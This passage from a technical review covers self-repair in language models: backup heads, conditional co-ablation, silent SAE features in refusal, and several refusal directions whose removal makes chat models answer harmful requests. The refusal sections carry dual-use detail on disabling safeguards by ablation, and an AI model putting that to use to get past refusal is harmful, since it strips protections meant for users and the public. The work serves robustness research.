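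Error correction may also describe the same behaviour as the counterweight law. A component that corrects whatever error remains would contribute more as the core contributes less, and if it corrected a fixed fraction of the error, its contribution would fall linearly as the core's rose. It would oppose the core when the draft overshot and support the answer when the draft fell short. Neither paper tests this connection.

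### Does a backup switch on, or does opposition ease?

A rise of 0.4 logits in a component's contribution could be a change from −0.4 to 0 or from 0 to 0.4. Both changes have the same effect on the output, but in the second case the component starts to support the behaviour. Checking the component's contribution in the intact model distinguishes the two cases.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small do more than stop opposing the right name. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the eight heads together already supported it before any ablation, so the end of opposition cannot explain their whole gain. Most of the backup heads measured in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* still count as counterweights, because a head can have a negative slope without opposing the right answer. For example, a head with an own value of 0.1 and a slope of −0.1 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.1 once the core's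 signal is gone. Several of the counterweights in Llama are roughly of this type, though their effects are tiny. "Released opposition" is a misleading term for such components, and "graded backup" would be closer.

The paper's more defensible claim is that the response was present all along, as a fixed sensitivity to the core. Testing this requires weakening the core gradually. A component with a fixed sensitivity would begin to change as soon as the core weakened a little, while a backup that switches on would stay flat until the core's signal fell below some level. The measured responses look gradual. However, the paper acknowledges that its results do not rule out a backup that has no sensitivity in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation.

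A developer can find traces of a standing sensitivity in advance, but might have to remove the main component to find a dormant backup. The team computed, from the weights alone, how closely the core's output aligns with what each later component reads. This alignment predicted which components would have the steepest slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. It predicted the components' ordinary effects in the intact model about equally well, so it identifies components that matter to the task rather than counterweights specifically.

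### Repair and model size

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* has the most direct evidence on whether repair grows or shrinks with scale. The study ablated retrieval heads on the IOI task in six Pythia models, which range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order. Ten heads can matter a lot in one model and little in another, so the comparison holds the removed direct contribution fixed at 0.5 logits.

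The damage removed 0.5 logits from the margin. The smallest model made up for about 0.55, leaving the margin slightly higher than before, while the largest made up for only about 0.12, leaving it 0.38 lower. Much of the difference came from copy suppression. The copy-suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model, a quarter of the intact margin, but only 0.2 in the largest, about 5%. The largest model therefore has little to regain when these heads subtract less.

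The researchers suggest that small models overshoot, first favouring the right name too strongly and later correcting this. They measured a provisional margin after each layer. In the four smaller models, it rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. Correcting an overshoot would require strong suppression, which could then be released. During training, overshoot and suppression broadly developed together. This is consistent with the explanation but does not establish it, since no one intervened on either.

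The other components also restored less of the margin in larger models. The researchers tested how much these responses still mattered by freezing selected heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. They removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. A negative loss in the table means the margin rose.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Margin lost | Margin lost, backup heads frozen | Margin lost, backup and copy-suppression heads frozen |
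|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the 12-billion-parameter model, freezing the backup heads increased the loss by 0.30 logits, even though the net response of all the remaining attention heads was only 0.07. So the backups were still helping to preserve the answer, and other changes probably offset most of what they added. The positive response was also spread across more heads, with 34 supplying 90% of it in the largest model, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. A developer who looked only at the small net repair in the large model would wrongly conclude that it had almost no backups.

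The downward trend also appeared in OPT, another model family. When the researchers compressed the retrieval heads of the Pythia models to 4 bits instead of ablating them, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between. Randomly pruning half of all the heads produced no steady trend.

The study covers only one narrow task, so the trend may not hold for other behaviours or for much larger models. All six models were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less training per parameter, which could affect how the task is distributed across their heads. McGrath and colleagues' figure of about 70% is well above the figure here for the Pythia model of similar size. They removed whole layers and tested factual recall, so the task and the type of damage may matter as much as model size.

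### Is repair an artefact of ablation?

An ablated model may be in a state that no input could produce. Training doesn't cover such states, so the model's response may tell us little about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda raise this objection to their own results. They first assumed that the self-repair was in some sense purposeful, but then found that the normalisation effect follows from simple arithmetic on the vector's length. They think many other instances of self-repair could be equally uninteresting side effects.

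Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation explains only up to about 30% of self-repair, which partly answers the concern that all of it is an artefact. They also recommend gentler interventions, such as avoiding zero ablation, which changes the vector's length the most, or holding the normalisation factor fixed during an ablation. Self-repair does not depend on zero ablation, since their main measurements used the more realistic resample ablation.

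In the dosed swaps in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, each core neuron stays between its values on two ordinary statements for doses between +1 and −1, and the counterweights still respond. The combination is still unnatural, because the core carries a signal from one statement while the rest of the network processes another. But the response changes smoothly from the intact state onwards, which is hard to explain as the model behaving erratically in a state it has never been in. The repair that follows weight compression is further evidence against that explanation.

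Another approach is to damage the network's input instead of the network itself. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers only on intact number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. When they then deleted or replaced some of the numbers, the models often still predicted the right continuation. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters also answered many questions correctly after the researchers removed, replaced or misspelled words.

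Garg and Beck tested where the recovery happens by replacing activations with those from the intact input, a few positions at a time. In the first layer of their 10-layer model, this had about 20 times more effect at the damaged positions than at the undamaged ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, the undamaged positions mattered more, and in the last layers nearly all the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction.

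These results show that models can recover from damaged input without any ablation, but they only weakly support self-repair as a real process. A sequence with a few missing numbers still contains enough information to work out the rule, so the model may use what is left without any component taking over from another. Garg and Beck call this a related but distinct problem.

The artefact objection is most serious for someone using ablations to learn how the intact model works. It offers little reassurance to a developer who relies on a clamped feature, because clamping is also an intervention of this kind and keeps the deployed model in unusual states whenever it runs. If a harmful behaviour survives only through a side effect of the clamping, users will still encounter it.

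## Finding parts that act only after another is removed

A developer who plans to rely on a clamped feature would want to know which other parts could take its place. Testing parts one at a time on the intact model can miss them entirely. Suppose that parts A and B carry the same signal and the output needs only one of them:

output = A + B − A × B

When A and B are both 1, the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Removing either A or B alone (setting it to 0) leaves the output at 1, but removing both takes it to 0. A third part, C, is also active but has no connection to the output.

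| Part | Activation | Output lost when removed alone | Change in output for a small change in the part | Output lost when removed after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers often rank components by ablating each one, or by its gradient, which is how much the output changes for a small change in the component. On the intact model, both scores are zero for all three parts, so A and B would rank no higher than C, although together they produce the whole output. Only the last column shows a difference between B and C, and researchers have to remove A before they can fill it in.

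The IOI task in GPT-2 small comes close to this case. Gong and colleagues found that removing only the eight backup heads lowers the margin by 0.30 logits, about as little as removing only the three main name movers. Removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30, but the model still gets 71% of the prompts right, so it does not rely on these heads alone.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turn the last column of the table into a search method, which they call conditional co-ablation. The analyst supplies a main set S of components already known to do the task. For IOI, S contains the three main name movers, and the other 141 heads are the candidates. The method has four steps for each candidate u:

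1. Remove u from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove S instead, and take the resulting output as a new baseline.
3. Remove u as well, and measure how much the output changes from the new baseline.
4. Subtract the effect in step 1 from the effect in step 3.

growth(u) = effect of removing u once S is gone − effect of removing u while S is present

The candidates with the most growth rank highest. Without the subtraction, the ranking would also favour heads that matter just as much in the intact model.

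Removing a head changes the logits of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The method summarizes these changes in one number, their variance, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no effect, as it should, because the probabilities stay the same. The calculation does not use the correct answer.

Gong and colleagues prove that scores that examine each component separately in the intact model cannot find some backups. They construct a case like the one above, in which a backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect of zero, so any score computed from these three quantities ranks them equally. The proof doesn't show that such cases occur in real networks, and it doesn't cover scores that compare components with each other.

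They also derive an exact identity, which holds for any network: the change in u's effect after S is removed equals the sum of all interactions between u and one or more members of S. The interaction between two parts is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, which for A and B is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The interaction of a larger group is the part of its joint effect that the smaller groups within it do not explain. With three heads in S, each candidate has seven such interactions, and the method measures their sum without measuring them individually. Interactions with opposite signs can cancel, so a candidate that interacts strongly with S may still show little growth.

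### How well the method finds known backups

Gong and colleagues score rankings of heads against the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues identified. The score is the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| How the heads are ranked | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
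| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head once S is gone | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two states | 0.941 |
| How closely the head's activity follows that of the main heads, intact model | 0.93 |
| How strongly the head attends to the right name, intact model | 0.96 |

Even with a score of 0.941, the analyst gets a list that mixes known backups with other heads. Only four of the eight known backups were among the eight heads with the most growth, and six were among the top twenty.

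To check that the ranking depends on which heads are removed, and not only on how much damage removing them does, the team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in damage, change in output and depth in the network. Using these sets as S gave a score of only about 0.40. Part of the correct S can be enough, since the strongest main name mover alone gave 0.94. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct S reduced the score to 0.74.

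The test may be circular, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by ablating the name movers, and another method that ablates the name movers should find them again. Gong and colleagues therefore used the intact model alone to make a second list of heads to test against. It has five heads that attend to the right name and can copy names, but contribute little. Three of the five are also on the original list. On the second list, growth scored 0.983, while the effect of removing each head from the intact model scored 0.444.

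The second key answers the objection, but it and the last two rows of the table also show that the intact model contains a good deal of information about its backups. To use this information, an analyst must know what job a backup would do or which main heads it should resemble. The known backups also respond to partial damage. When the team turned the main heads down by a quarter at a time, the backups' outputs grew in nearly equal steps, to 15% above normal, as one would expect if the backups are always sensitive to the main heads' output.

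Gong and colleagues also tested whether adding the heads they found made the circuit description more complete. Following Wang and colleagues' method, they removed the same heads, here S, from the circuit and the whole model, then compared the losses in margin. The losses differed by 0.47 logits for the circuit without backups. Adding the eight heads with the most growth cut the difference to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' circuit. But choosing heads only by their effect after S was removed cut it further, to 0.18, even though that ranking is much worse at finding the known backups. A small difference is therefore weak evidence that the right heads were added.

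The results are also weaker outside GPT-2 small. The induction tests on eight other models had no list of known backup heads to check against, so the team could only measure damage. Removing the main heads and the ten heads with the most growth did on average 6.70 times as much damage as removing the main heads and ten random heads. Choosing the ten heads by a gradient-based score on the intact model gave a slightly higher ratio, 6.86, so these tests do not show that conditioning on S helps. This may be partly because removing any important head does damage, whether or not it is a backup. In a more direct test, the team measured how much each head contributed to repair after an ablation. Across twelve combinations of task format and main set, the rank correlation between growth and repair was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12.

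### The analyst has to know what to remove

The main limit of conditional co-ablation is that the analyst must already know S, and Gong and colleagues treat finding S as a separate problem. For IOI, researchers could take S from a detailed study of that task, but few behaviours that matter for safety have been studied in such detail.

A developer who clamps a feature has a candidate for S and could run the search with the clamp in place. The search may find the feature's backups if the feature is the main cause of the behaviour. If the feature only correlates with the behaviour, the search starts from the wrong component, and starting from matched sets of wrong heads gave rankings no better than chance.

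The method can also miss backups when there are several. Suppose that any one of three parts, A, B and D, is enough to produce the output, and the analyst knows only about A. With A removed, removing B leaves D to produce the output, and removing D leaves B. Both therefore show zero growth, just like an irrelevant part. The analyst could find D only after adding B to S, but has no reason to do that based on the search. So a backup may exist even if no candidate shows any growth.

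### Silent features in refusal

Safety claims usually concern SAE features, which are much finer units than attention heads. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) report what looks like the same effect among these features. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B for a set of SAE features such that ablating them together makes the model comply instead of refusing. They found such a set for 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in LLaMA. Together, the sets contained 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in LLaMA.

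They then found that 1,656 of the Gemma features and 77 of the LLaMA features were inactive on the prompts concerned. Ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so leaving these features out of the ablation should have made no difference. But without them, the number of prompts on which the ablation worked fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, and from about 600 to 372 in LLaMA.

Prakash and colleagues say the "only plausible explanation" is that ablating the active features lets silent ones switch on and compensate. Part of this inference holds, because if a feature is at zero throughout the intact run and ablating it still has an effect, it must become active once other features are gone. This doesn't show that it takes over their role, and the evidence for that differs between the two models.

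In LLaMA, 74% of the silent features switched on at system tokens, which the chat format adds to the user's text. About 97% of these did so at the token that marks the beginning of the text. This token comes before the prompt, and information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so activation there depends on the ablation and not on whether the request is harmful. A feature that switches on there can still affect refusal, because later positions can draw on the first one. But the ablation may be disturbing a signal that is the same for every prompt, which would explain the activation without a spare refusal feature.

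*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how the effect of removing neurons can mislead. In the small model Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons therefore looked important for recalling capitals. But their values were nearly the same for every question, and replacing them with values from other questions changed almost nothing. The model depended on these values, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information specific to the question.

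The evidence for replacement is stronger in Gemma, where the silent features switched on at many different tokens and the beginning-of-text token accounted for only 16%. Prakash and colleagues also forced these features on while the model answered harmless requests. When asked about the benefits of meditation, Gemma replied that meditation is illegal and that it would not answer. The same test in LLaMA mostly produced garbled text, some of which repeated the word "no". The Gemma result shows that the features can push the model towards refusal, but it doesn't show that they reach values as high as those used in the test, or have this effect, when an ablation switches them on.

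The SAE itself could also produce some of the new activity. It computes a feature's strength by comparing the activation with a fixed direction, and the feature counts as active only if its strength is above a threshold. If the ablated feature had been lowering an inactive feature's strength, removing it could raise that strength above the threshold, even though no later component had changed its output.

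Another possibility is that some features were never silent. Prakash and colleagues describe ablating only the inactive features and discarding the prompts where this had no effect. If those features had been at zero everywhere, they would have discarded every prompt. Either the description is loosely worded or some of the features were active at tokens that the check did not cover, perhaps in the model's response.

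The control used by Prakash and colleagues does not settle whether the silent features replace the active ones. They ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen active features, which almost never stopped a refusal. A test of replacement would ablate the active features in each set together with randomly chosen silent ones. If that stopped refusals as often as ablating the original set, the silent features they found would not be special. Another SAE might also give a different list of silent features. The paper cites a finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

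In both models, ablating only the features that were active on a prompt worked much less often than ablating the full set. Whatever the reason, someone who ablates only the active features may fail to block a behaviour.

### The cost of testing every combination

In principle, a developer could do without S by testing every combination of features. For a dictionary of 10,000 features, the numbers are:

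pairs = 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000

triples = 10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 ÷ 6 = 166,616,670,000

At 1,000 tests per second, with one prompt per test, the pairs would take 14 hours and the triples more than five years. With 100 prompts per test, the pairs would take 58 days and the triples over 500 years. There are about 416 trillion sets of four. Many real dictionaries are larger, including the ones Prakash and colleagues used for Gemma, which have about 65,000 features in each layer.

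Testing only the features that are active on a prompt would be faster, but it would miss every silent feature, which made up about two thirds of the Gemma features in the refusal experiment. The Gemma SAEs have roughly 40 to 80 active features per token in each layer. Seventy features form 2,415 pairs and 54,740 triples, which would take about a minute to test at the same speed.

Conditional co-ablation takes little computation because it keeps S fixed. With one feature as S, scanning about 10,000 candidates takes about 20,000 ablated runs per prompt, compared with 50 million for all pairs. Gong and colleagues scanned all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B in six minutes on one graphics processor. If the developer does not know S and tries every feature as S, the search takes as much computation as testing all pairs. Even that search would miss any backup that shows an effect only after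 two other features are removed.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

An analyst who takes S from a published circuit also assumes that the circuit is correct. Researchers usually accept a circuit if it reproduces the model's behaviour when it runs without the rest of the network. Several circuits can pass this test for the same behaviour, a problem known as non-identifiability.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The team ran every possible circuit in this network on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then counted the ways to interpret each of these circuits' neurons as logic gates consistent with the observed activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit.

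The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts, because the team skipped the largest circuits. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond four functions did not clearly reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

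Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale needs to show why. The counts also overstate how much the circuits differ, because circuits did not have to be minimal. Two of the 85 may differ only by a connection that does nothing.

A blocking claim depends on whether the circuits have a part in common. If all 85 ran through one neuron, removing that neuron would disable them all, so a complete bottleneck can exist even when there are many valid circuits. The claim fails if two circuits can each produce the behaviour and share no part that the developer has blocked.

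Yavuz looked for non-overlapping sets of neurons in language models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two-step questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate step is Simba, and the right answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This usually changed the model's preferred answer from the right answer to the intermediate one, such as from Scar to Simba. Replacing the values of random neurons never did.

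Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test all of them. Often a few neurons were enough to change the answer. Among questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it on 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model's margin for the right answer was small (13 of 15 cases) than when it was large (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large margins after seeing some of the results and describes the study as pilot-scale, so this difference needs confirmation.

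If "Simba" stood for a harmful answer, blocking one of these subsets could leave the other able to produce it. The experiment doesn't show that the model would use the second subset without intervention, because Yavuz supplied the neurons' values from another question.

Papers on larger circuits disagree about how much the differences between circuits matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task fixed, in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The search returned circuits with different structures that could replace one another, so an analyst could mistake them for separate mechanisms. The paper leaves open whether circuits made of features have the same problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) obtained different circuits by making different but defensible choices in the analysis, and reports that these circuits could not replace one another.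 If that holds more widely, an analyst's choice of method could affect which mechanism a safety case describes.

There is also some evidence of circuits without any bottleneck. According to Yavuz's summary, Chen and colleagues (2026) found several circuits for the same task in large language models, each of which reproduced the model's behaviour. Even in one that used very few connections, no single connection was indispensable.

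## Behaviours carried by several directions: the case of refusal

Researchers have measured the directions for refusal more than those for any other safety behaviour. Many components can write along a direction, so unlike an attention head or an SAE feature, it belongs to no single part of the network. Since 2024, researchers have found more and more directions that affect refusal. These directions are not necessarily backups for one another, because several can carry a signal for refusal even if none can replace another.

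### The single direction of 2024

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that one direction appeared to control refusal in many open chat models. Removing it from the residual stream made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

They estimated the direction as a difference in means, where *h* is the activation at a chosen layer and token position:

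*r* = mean of *h* over harmful requests − mean of *h* over harmless requests

Removing the direction means projecting it out. With *r̂* for *r* scaled to length 1,

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r̂*) *r̂*

The dot product *h* · *r̂* measures how far the activation extends along the direction. If *h* is (3, 4) and *r̂* is (1, 0), the dot product is 3, and projecting out the direction leaves (0, 4).

Researchers usually apply the projection at every layer and token position, which makes it stricter than ablating a head. After a head is ablated, a later head can write the same signal again. The projection also removes anything later components write along the direction, so a backup can restore the behaviour only if it uses a different direction.

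The 2024 method could not have found such a backup, because a difference in means yields exactly one vector for each layer and position. Researchers needed a different method to find out whether other directions also control refusal.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation instead of averaging to find the direction. They adjusted a random direction until adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. They also penalised any direction whose removal changed the answers to harmless requests. They used models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

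The optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction, with fewer side effects. For example, removing the difference-in-means direction from Gemma 2 2B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it to 51.4. The difference-in-means direction therefore seems to include some information unrelated to refusal.

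Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions that all control refusal. They described each region as a cone, which consists of every combination

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ

where the basis directions *b* are at right angles to each other and no λ is negative. With two basis directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane. A negative λ would push against refusal, which is why the definition excludes it.

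Wollschläger and colleagues found such cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. To check a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and removed each one in turn. More of the sampled directions had little effect as the number of dimensions grew, especially in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four. They suggest that larger models have more room for distinct directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 1,536 in the smallest version they tested.

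A cone does not by itself show that refusal has several mechanisms. Suppose refusal depends on only one direction, *v*, which lies halfway between the basis directions *b*₁ and *b*₂. Each basis direction is then at 45 degrees to *v*, so projecting out either one halves the activation's component along *v*. If the remaining half is too small to trigger refusal, removing either basis direction will stop refusal. The search would then report a two-dimensional cone even though refusal depends only on *v*.

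### Orthogonal directions can still interact

One way to exclude this overlap is to look for a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. Projecting out one of two orthogonal directions doesn't change the activation's component along the other at that layer. But the next layer computes its output from the altered activation, so it may add less along the other direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues measured how closely activations on 128 harmful instructions aligned with each of two orthogonal refusal directions. Removing either direction reduced alignment with the other in later layers, so the network's computation connected the two even though they were orthogonal.

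They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions *u* and *v* are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every one of those layers,

cos(*h*, *v*) = cos(*h* after removing *u*, *v*)

cos(*h*, *u*) = cos(*h* after removing *v*, *u*)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Under this condition, removing one direction does not change how strongly the activations express the other. In practice, the search penalised changes in these cosines at the last token of harmful instructions, so the independence is approximate and applies mainly at that position.

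Even under this condition, the search found several directions whose removal produced more harmful answers than removing random directions. Each new direction had to be independent of the difference in means and of all the directions found before it. The effect declined as the search continued. Even the first direction gave only partial control over refusal. The team describes its success rate as similar to the 36% they obtained with text suffixes designed to suppress it. The decline may mean that a model has only a few independent refusal directions, or it may result from the search itself, since every added condition makes the optimisation harder.

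The suffixes also show that some inputs can suppress the first independent direction, so the model can reach this part of the activation space without an experimenter intervening.

The effects of these directions also accumulate. Gemma 2 2B gave harmful answers more often as the team removed more independent directions together. Removing four or more led to harmful answers more often than removing the difference in means alone, though the increases then became smaller. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers produced no similar increase, which suggests that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

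However, representationally independent directions do not compensate for each other's removal, so their independence is not evidence of self-repair. If *v* compensated for the loss of *u*, removing *u* would make the activations express *v* more strongly, and the two would fail the test. Independent directions could still be redundant in a simpler way, if each was always strong enough to cause refusal on its own.

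### Different kinds of refusal

A chat model may decline a request because it is harmful, lacks necessary information, or asks for something the model cannot do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated a separate difference in means for each of 11 categories of refusal. These included hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete requests, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. They used versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

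Joad and colleagues describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between these directions as typical. Of the 55 pairs in Gemma, 18 fall in that range, 26 are above it and 11 are below. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes are nearly the same (0.92), while those for incomplete requests and for wrongly refused harmless requests are almost at right angles (−0.06). Sampling noise cannot explain the differences, since repeated estimates of the same category's direction had average cosines of about 0.95 or more.

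A difference in means includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts on average, such as topic or phrasing, so it may capture more than refusal. Joad and colleagues found an example in Gemma. They compared the usual direction, which separates refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones, with one that separates refused harmless requests from answered harmless ones. Both directions separate refusals from answers, but the cosine between them was only about 0.10. So the usual "refusal direction" mostly reflects the contrast between harmful and harmless requests.

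Although the 11 directions differ geometrically, they had similar effects. Added to Gemma at high strength, each one made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. This similarity alone would prove little, because a model pushed that hard refuses almost everything, so weaker settings are more informative. Adding the direction for help with crimes at moderate strength made the model refuse 98% of harmful and 66% of harmless requests. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person had almost the same effect at twice that strength, with rates of 100% and 66%. The directions thus seem to produce much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but some need more strength than others.

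Steering along different directions changed how the model refused. When asked how to steal from an old lady, a model steered along one direction replied that it was a text-based AI without a body. When steered along another, it replied that stealing was illegal and immoral.

To explain this mixture of similarity and difference, Joad and colleagues looked at SAE features at the token just before the response. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. In each of three Gemma layers, between 878 and 893 features were among the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. Others ranked that high for only one or a few categories and matched particular topics or styles of refusal.

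This supports the idea of a shared core with category-specific additions, but the overlap probably overstates the size of the core. Only dozens of features are active at each token, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many with scores close to zero. The steering experiments in the same study used only ten features per category.

Joad and colleagues also tested Gemma after removing a single direction estimated from safety refusals. Before the removal, Gemma refused all 47 test requests in each category. Afterwards, it refused none of the requests for hate speech, crimes or inappropriate content, but it still refused 34 to 45% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities, or that treated it as a person.

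Other components must therefore support these refusals, but they need not be backups for refusing *harmful* requests. A model may decline to draw a portrait because it lacks image tools, whatever happens to its representation of harm.

### Several signals without a backup

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested whether the additional directions protect refusal. They removed the difference-in-means direction from four chat models and gave each 200 harmful requests. An automatic classifier judged whether the answers were harmful.

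| Model | Harmful answers, intact model | After removing the difference in means | After removing an optimised direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 66.5% | 63.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 2.5% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 2.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 1.5% | 60.0% | 44.0% |

They conclude that any redundancy among the refusal directions is not functional, since removing one direction is enough to disable refusal. The evidence is strong for Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B. In the other two models, at least a third of the requests still received no harmful answer after the removal. Some of those responses may have been refusals that relied on other directions, and others may have been confused or harmless answers.

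This result is compatible with the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found in models from two of the same families. Suppose a model adds its signals along two directions, A and B, and refuses if the sum exceeds a threshold. For a harmless request, both signals are zero.

| Signal along A and B | Threshold | Intact | A removed | B removed | Harmless request with 2 added along B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
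| 1 and 1 | 1.5 | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| 2 and 0.5 | 1.5 | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

All three models carry the signal in two directions, and adding enough along B makes each one refuse. Only the model in the last row can lose either direction and still refuse. In the top row, refusal needs both signals, so the second direction adds another way for refusal to fail. In the middle row, B can cause refusal when amplified, but at its normal strength it is too weak to replace A. The number of directions therefore does not measure functional redundancy, which depends on whether the remaining signals are strong enough to produce the behaviour without the one removed.

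This distinction is especially important because Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions whose removal, on its own, makes the model answer harmful requests. Both A and B would qualify in the top row, but neither would in the bottom row, where each is a true backup for the other. Finding many directions that pass this test therefore means finding many weak points.

Coalson and Hong's test can also miss redundancy. In the bottom row, the activation for a harmful request is (1, 1) if A and B are the two axes. The difference in means is also (1, 1), since both signals are zero for harmless requests. Projecting out that direction removes both signals, and the model answers. Removing one direction can therefore disable refusal even in a model with two redundant signals, if the signals rise together in a fixed proportion. The test establishes that a single direction is a point of failure,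 but not how many mechanisms write along it.

The same reasoning applies to the silent refusal features that Prakash and colleagues reported in a version of Gemma 2 2B. If those features become active after other features are ablated but write partly along the refusal direction, projecting out that direction at every layer removes that part of their contribution too. They could compensate for missing SAE features and still fail to compensate for the loss of the direction.

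Coalson and Hong also found evidence in trained models that causing refusal and backing it up are different abilities. In one version of Llama3-8B, they identified ten directions during additional safety training. Adding any one of five of them to harmless requests reduced the share that the model answered to below 80%. But as they removed more of the ten directions, harmful answers rose steadily from 0 to 97%. Training designed to build redundancy produced a very different result, discussed with the effects of further training.

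Dependence on one direction also matters when nobody edits the model's activations. Coalson and Hong tested six jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal), and all six reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction, by up to 83%. A further experiment on Gemma2-9B tested whether this reduction helps cause the jailbreak's success or only accompanies it. After some additional refusal training, one jailbreak still succeeded on 82% of requests and suppressed the direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction while the model generated its answer lowered the success rate to 0%, compared with 80% for adding a random vector of the same length.

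### Does one direction suffice in larger models?

The workshop paper *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports, in contrast to Coalson and Hong, that removing one direction suppresses refusal in smaller models but is not enough in models with 8 billion parameters or more. Winninger tested four Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and Qwen2.5-7B, which does not.

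Winninger trained a classifier to distinguish activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones, then extracted the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. Winninger compared this method with the difference in means and two other methods. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | Intact | One direction removed, range over methods | Five removed, Winninger's method |
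|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 62–77% | 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 73–80% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 45–52% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2–23% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 0–6% | 19% |

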